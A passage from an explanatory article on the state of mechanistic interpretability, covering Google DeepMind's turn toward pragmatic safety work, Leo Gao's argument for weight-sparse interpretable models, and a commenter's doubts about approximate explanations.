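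They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead. Such a pattern can be useful whether ten or ten thousand neurons produce it. But finding a pattern for honesty, for example, doesn't rule out a harmful behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

Google DeepMind's team reached a similar practical conclusion for a wider range of reasons. By mid-2025, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda, Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In a December post, the team listed two obstacles related to distributed computation, superposition and self-repair. They also listed the persistent errors of feature dictionaries, the cost of models designed to be interpretable, and the complexity of agents that use tools over many steps. The team think models have some legible structure plus a long tail of messy heuristics, but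 say their change of direction doesn't depend on this. Their strongest argument is that simpler work on concrete safety problems seems to achieve more. They still consider full reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers. In a comment under the post, someone who was evidently Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, answered days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The IOI circuit needed 26 heads with 64 channels each. The sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the sparse models were built to be interpretable. He also acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. He still thinks an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1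 is within reach, and that researchers would learn from it how to make the next one.

One commenter replied that people can't keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question about the model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it overturns the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer.
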